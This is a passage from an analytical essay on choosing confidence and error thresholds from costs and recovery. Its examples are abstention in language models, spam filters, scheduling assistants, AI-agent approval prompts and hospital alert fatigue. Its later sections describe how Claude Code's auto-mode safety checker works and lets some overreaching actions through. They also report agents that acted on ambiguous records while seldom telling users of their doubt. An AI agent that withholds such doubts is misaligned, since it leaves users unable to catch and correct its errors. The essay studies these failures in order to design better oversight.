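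By that measure, RLEC and RLCR are close. Over all the questions, RLCR scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC scored higher with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). RLEC offers finer control, because the RLCR model gave its confidence only in steps of 10 points. On competition maths, RLEC's behaviour changed smoothly as the target rose one point at a time, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

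RLCR has a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. It shows its confidence, so two people with different error costs can use the same answer, and a deployer can change the target later without running the model again. RLEC is more convenient when no program processes the model's answer before the user sees it, such as when someone types a target into a chat.

### Rankings and deductions that developers have chosen

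Since most people never state a target, developers have to choose a default. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues shorten this to right answer, no answer and wrong answer, and call the ranking vague. It is consistent with a wrong-answer penalty of either 0.01 or 1,000, so it doesn't specify how sure a model needs to be.

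Numerical scores would settle that and also determine when to hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, abstaining 0, a hedged wrong answer −1, and a confident wrong answer −3. The model should then abstain when it is less than 56% sure, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead, the model should hedge up to 98%. Both sets of scores agree with the Model Spec's ranking.

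Some benchmarks do set a numerical penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, uses the same deduction in its main index. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on this test in April 2026, the highest of any model up to then. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten and abstained on the rest. Out of 100 questions, that means about 57 right answers, 37 wrong ones and 6 abstentions, or a net score of about 20.

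Whether 20 is a good score depends on the deduction for a wrong answer. If the scoring deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the same results would score −54. On these questions, anyone who minds a wrong answer more than about 1.5 times as much as they value a right one would be better off with a model that never answered.

### Whose penalty?

Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer is easy to explain, but it sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which nobody derived from what users want. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and its users. They think arbitrary or even random confidence targets are enough for comparing models on benchmarks, as long as the prompt states them.

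That is reasonable for a test, but it doesn't help a company decide what its chatbot should do when someone asks about a drug dose. RLEC's training also used random targets, which went no higher than 90%, with further tests up to 95%. A person who thinks a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good needs a target of 99%.

A deployer can at least choose a confidence target for its own product and put it in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. A pharmacy might choose 99% and a pub quiz app 0%. But the deployer's interests can differ from its users'. A company that loses customers whenever its chatbot says "I don't know" has a reason to set the target too low, particularly if customers seldom find out which answers were wrong.

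Surveys about accuracy in general don't fill the gap. Besanson and Todeschini's, for example, didn't ask people to weigh wrong answers against refusals.

Researchers could use metric elicitation to estimate a user's confidence target by showing the user the results of two real models and asking which they prefer. Per 1,000 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini gave 206 right answers and 768 wrong ones, while GPT-5-mini gave 160 right and 208 wrong. Choosing o4-mini means accepting 560 more wrong answers for 46 more right ones, which makes sense only for someone whose confidence target is below about 8%. If the user chose GPT-5-mini, a few more comparisons would narrow down their target.

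The results would have to show which answers were wrong. Users often can't spot a confident mistake in an ordinary chat, so their ratings would make wrong answers seem less harmful than they are, much as such ratings reward sycophancy. Researchers would also have to ask about each subject separately.

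## Confirmation, undo and recovery: how error handling changes the costs

A spam filter that deletes a good message does more harm than one that returns it and asks the sender to try again. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) therefore gave each way of handling blocked mail its own cost ratio, the number of missed spam messages that are as bad as one blocked good message. They set the ratio at 999 if the filter deletes blocked mail. They set it at 9 if the filter returns the message and asks the sender to forward it to a private, unfiltered address, because resending a message takes more work than deleting a spam message. If the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work, the ratio could be 1. With these ratios, the filter should block a message when the probability of spam is above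 0.999, 0.9 or 0.5 respectively.

They tested naive Bayes filters on 1,099 personal emails. In a companion study, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues used 2,893 messages, mostly from a linguistics mailing list. They scored each filter by its total cost ratio, the cost of having no filter divided by the cost of the filter's errors. A filter with a score below 1 is worse than no filter. The table gives the range for four versions of the filter.

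| What happens to blocked mail | Blocked message to missed spam | Total cost ratio, personal email | Total cost ratio, mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 999 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.23 to 2.86 |
| Returned, sender's work counted | 9 to 1 | 2.20 to 2.83 | 3.62 to 3.94 |
| Returned, sender's work ignored | 1 to 1 | 4.29 to 4.95 | 4.63 to 5.66 |

At 999, six of the eight results were worse than no filter. The two exceptions blocked no good messages, but only with one particular number of words as inputs. At 9 and 1, every version was better than no filter.

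One of the mailing-list filters caught about 355 of the 481 spam messages, missed 126 and blocked 2 good messages. If the filter deletes blocked mail, each blocked good message costs 999 times as much as a missed spam message, so the errors cost 2 × 999 + 126 = 2,124, compared with 481 for deleting all the spam by hand. If senders resend their blocked messages, each one costs only 9 times as much as a missed spam message, and the same errors cost 2 × 9 + 126 = 144.

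### The effective cost of an error

A cost of 9 assumes that every sender resends the message, but some won't. An airline's booking system, for example, would ignore the request. In general,

effective cost = r × recovery cost + (1 − r) × full cost

where r is the chance that somebody recovers from the error. Many email programs move suspected spam to a folder instead of returning it. If losing a good message costs 999, finding it in the folder costs 5, and users find 99% of such messages, the effective cost is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 999 = 14.9. The threshold then falls from 0.999 to about 0.94.

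| Chance of recovery (r) | Effective cost of a blocked message | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 502 | 0.998 |
| 90% | 104 | 0.991 |
| 99% | 14.9 | 0.937 |
| 99.9% | 6.0 | 0.857 |

If users recover half of the good messages sent to the folder, it hardly changes the threshold. Even if they recover 99%, two thirds of the effective cost comes from the 1% they never find. Halving that 1% would reduce the effective cost as much as eliminating the cost of recovering the other 99%.

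A high r is hard to reach because the user has to notice the error, do so in time and be able to fix it. If each condition has a 90% chance of being met, given the ones before it, r is only about 73%.

Using averages can also understate the effective cost when users are less likely to recover from the most harmful errors. Suppose nine in ten blocked messages are newsletters, which cost 10 to lose and which users always find. The tenth is a job offer, which costs 1,000 to lose and which users find only half the time because they weren't expecting it. On average, losing a message costs 109 and r is 95%. With a recovery cost of 5, applying the formula to these averages gives an effective cost of about 10, but applying it to each kind of message and then averaging the results gives about 55. A designer should therefore estimate r separately for the most harmful errors.

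### Changing the error handling changes the threshold

A cost ratio from a survey or past decisions is valid only for the error handling that people had in mind. Users who expect a filter to delete blocked mail may give a ratio of 999. If the company later adds a spam folder but keeps the threshold at 0.999, the filter will let through much more spam than it needs to. One of the mailing-list filters caught 63% of spam at a threshold of 0.999 and 78% at 0.9, using the best number of words for each threshold.

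The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the company starts emptying the folder every week instead of every month, r might fall from 99% to 90%. For a message with a 95% chance of being spam, letting it through has an expected cost of 0.95. The expected cost of blocking it rises from 0.05 × 14.9 = 0.75 to 0.05 × 104 = 5.2. The filter will keep blocking such messages until somebody raises the threshold, even though the model is as accurate as before.

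Outside changes can have similar effects. Androutsopoulos and colleagues suggested protecting the private address with a riddle, such as "What is the capital of France?", because it would be impractical for spammers to answer thousands by hand. A spammer with a language model can now answer them automatically.

The designer therefore has to choose the threshold and the error handling together, and review both when either changes. It helps to ask users separately how bad an error would be if nobody caught it and how much trouble it would be to fix. Users are poor judges of r, but the designer can measure it by recording how many errors people reverse. If the costs are part of the training loss, changing the error handling may also mean retraining the model.

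### Two scheduling assistants

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether people mind some errors more than others in an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. When the user clicks a highlight, the assistant offers to add the meeting to their calendar. They recruited 400 people to handle 20 emails each, and analysed data from the 325 who passed the attention checks. They compared two versions of the assistant, both right about 10 of the 20 emails. One made 8 false alarms and missed 2 requests, while the other made 2 false alarms and missed 8.

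| | More false alarms | More misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (11-point scale) | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptability (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The researchers had expected the opposite result, since practitioners generally believed that users dislike false alarms more. They suggest that recovery explains the difference, because a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to find a missed request by reading carefully and then enter the meeting by hand. This is plausible, but they didn't vary how hard each error was to recover from, so they didn't test it. A direct test would make false alarms harder to undo, for instance by having the assistant add meetings to the calendar automatically, and see whether users' preference changed.

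The wording of the accuracy scale, which ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meetings", may also have affected the ratings. The version with more false alarms detected 5 of 7 meeting requests and the other detected 5 of 13, so anyone who took the scale literally would have rated the first version higher. This doesn't explain the difference in acceptability, which the researchers measured with separate questions.

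### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A system can also ask the user before it acts. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then filled in an appointment, asked the user about it or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility. The same rule works with costs, as in this invented example:

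| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, asking costs 1 and doing nothing costs 4p. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask between 25% and 90%, and act above 90%. These thresholds resemble those for referring cases to a doctor, except that LookOut asks the user instead.

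An easy undo narrows the range of p in which asking is best. If undo reduces the cost of an unwanted appointment from 10 to 2, LookOut should act whenever p is above 50%. If the cost falls to 1, LookOut should never ask, and should act whenever p is above 20%. Asking can also stop being worthwhile when the user is busy. If a question costs 3 instead of 1, and an unwanted appointment still costs 10, LookOut should act when p is above 71% and otherwise do nothing.

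Horvitz notes that these costs change from moment to moment. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, and the system doing nothing is worse for someone in a hurry. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. It also made its wrong guesses less disruptive. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week, and if the user ignored a question, it apologised and disappeared.

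### Which questions are worth asking

Software agents based on language models face the same choice when they book flights or edit files. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate how much a question would improve its next decision and subtract the user's effort in answering. In the LookOut example, at p = 70%, acting has an expected cost of 3 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 2.8. A reliable answer would avoid the 2.8, so LookOut should ask. If undo had reduced the cost of an unwanted appointment to 2, acting would have an expected cost of only 0.6, too little to justify the question. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

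Reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. An agent may not know whether a traveller prefers the third floor or the fourth, but the answer hardly matters if the traveller would be happy with either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found that agents completed more tasks successfully, and asked fewer questions, when they chose questions by their effect on decisions rather than choosing those that reduced uncertainty most. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can be valuable because it authorises an action. Timing matters too, because an answer that arrives after a payment can't prevent it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people take time to recover from badly timed interruptions.

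Looking something up often takes less effort than asking the user. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search showed one reservation and reported that there were two, 23 of 36 older agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it listed both, only 6 did. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second record and then never went ahead. But when the search returned one record and gave no hint of another, even these models acted at least 93% of the time, since an agent with no reason for doubt won't ask, however easy asking is.

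Better tools can prevent this kind of error. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode, and had the lookup return that customer first. Older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the second customer, provided that the customer knew the street and answered truthfully.

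### What it takes to undo an action

An undo command is useful only if it reverses the harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: somebody must have a full record of it, the person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting an email from the "sent" folder fails the last condition, because the recipient still has it.

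Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can reliably reverse. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class. This count is rough because the labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI assistance, and agreed with 75 but rated 67 of the tools as harder to reverse than the drafts had.

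Their experiments also show that undo can cause a new error. If an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the agent restores its saved copy, the colleague's paragraph disappears. A method that merged both sets of changes kept the paragraph but left a person to resolve overlapping edits. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that nobody can recover the time and computing already spent on an action, so the recovery cost is never quite zero.

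Few agents can reverse much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that undoing the consequences of a bad memory was the rarest of the abilities it looked for. Undoing them was even rarer when they were payments, deletions or other effects outside the agent's own memory.

Undo only helps if the user learns of the mistake. Zhao and colleagues told 13 older agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 that went ahead when two records matched, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. Making the action reversible therefore led to more errors without ensuring users would discover them. If an agent mentions the doubt 40% of the time, and users otherwise notice 20% of mistakes, r is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%, even if undo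 works every time.

### When users approve everything

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

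In one experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which another model checks the commands, blocked 89%.

The effect on costs is large. In this example, 1% of commands are harmful, each harmful one does 1,000 units of harm, and reading a request costs the user 1 unit. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are invented.

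| Error handling | Average cost per command |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Ask every time, user catches 13.6% | 9.6 |
| Ask every time, user catches 5% | 10.5 |
| Automatic check that blocks 89% | 1.1, plus the cost of wrongly blocked commands |
| Undo that works 95% of the time and costs 5 | 0.5 |

If confirmation prompts catch 5% of mistakes, they are worse than no protection. Undo takes the least effort because users need it only after a mistake, but many harmful commands can't be undone.

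Users may catch more mistakes if an agent asks for confirmation less often. If the agent asks about all 100 commands in a long session, the user may have a 5% chance of catching the single dangerous one. If it asks about only the ten riskiest, these include the dangerous command 90% of the time, and the user catches it 17% of the time when asked, the chance is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. This assumes that the number of requests caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but the testers may have become tired instead.

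The result also calls for some caution because Anthropic sells the product and designed the automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Choosing which actions need approval is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs by an agent and counted how many approval requests different rules would have produced. Their rule, based on how hard actions are to reverse, would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. Their rule therefore didn't save users any effort, but it did cover more of the harmful actions in another set of runs, where attackers had tried to hijack the agent.

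### A checker that can afford false alarms

Auto mode shows how error handling can be part of a classifier's design. A fast first stage checks for dangerous actions and tends to block when uncertain. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of them. That rate would be far too high if the first stage's decisions were final, but a slower second stage rechecks every flagged action and reduces the rate to 0.4%. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions. On a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

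If 0.4% of safe actions are wrongly blocked, a task with 500 checked actions has about an 87% chance of at least one wrong block. Ending the task each time would make auto mode useless for long jobs. Instead, Claude Code gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic could tolerate the 0.4% rate because a wrong block usually leads only to a retry, and a task of that length averages about two. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to the user.

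### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Medicine has had a similar problem for much longer. Many hospital computer systems warn doctors when two drugs may interact, but let them override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined results from earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. In the records examined by *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

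Researchers often call this alert fatigue, meaning that people start ignoring alerts because they get too many or most are irrelevant. But a doctor who overrides an irrelevant alert is making the right decision. O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Anthropic's experiment comes close to this measure, because every tester should have rejected the dangerous command.

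In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of alert fatigue in records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, such as one about a vaccine, for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept it for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to new reminders over time.

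If the number of reminders causes this decline, adding more can reduce the total that clinicians act on. Say a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 40% of them:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

Beyond three reminders per visit, each additional one reduces the total number that clinicians act on. The clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied received a median of 3.2 per visit. However, the researchers did not control how many reminders each clinician received, so those who got more may have differed in other ways. A hospital could test the effect by removing repeated reminders for some clinicians and not for others.

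The usual formula for setting an alert's threshold treats a false alarm as a small, fixed cost, but each one may also make clinicians less likely to act on the next real warning. If an extra false alarm wastes 1 unit of time and leads, on average, to 0.01 more missed warnings at 200 units each, its total cost is 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3 units. The threshold should then be higher than the formula gives for a cost of 1.

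### Safety nets and poor models

A safety net gives developers less reason to reduce the errors it covers, which could become an excuse to release a poor model. In the email example, preventing a blocked message is worth 999 without a spam folder and only about 15 with one. If 15 is the true cost to everyone, putting less effort into these errors is reasonable, because the developer can work on more harmful ones instead. Most of the filters from 2000 would have been worse than nothing without a safety net but useful with one, so insisting on a nearly perfect model would have left people deleting all their spam by hand.

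The problem is more serious when the estimate of r is too high. Lowering the threshold puts more messages in the spam folder, which makes each good message there harder to find. If r falls from 99% to 95% as a result, the effective cost rises from 15 to 55 and the new threshold is too low. The designer has to measure r again after each change.

Recovery may also impose costs on people other than the deployer, and those costs belong in the calculation. The ratio of 1 in the first table is right only if the sender's time doesn't matter. Similarly, a company that leaves customers to find and correct its mistakes can record the saving without recording their work.

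A safeguard can also fail for the same reason as the model. An agent that has no information about the second Sophia Silva can't warn the user about her. In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, auto mode's checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The agent may well have made the same mistake.

Developers can guard against these problems by reporting both how many errors the model makes and how many remain after recovery. If the model makes more errors but the same number remain, the system has become more dependent on recovery. Developers can also plant harmless test errors, as Anthropic did, and count how many of them people catch. When an action can't be reversed, r is close to zero once the system has acted, so developers need a better model, a higher threshold or a check beforehand.
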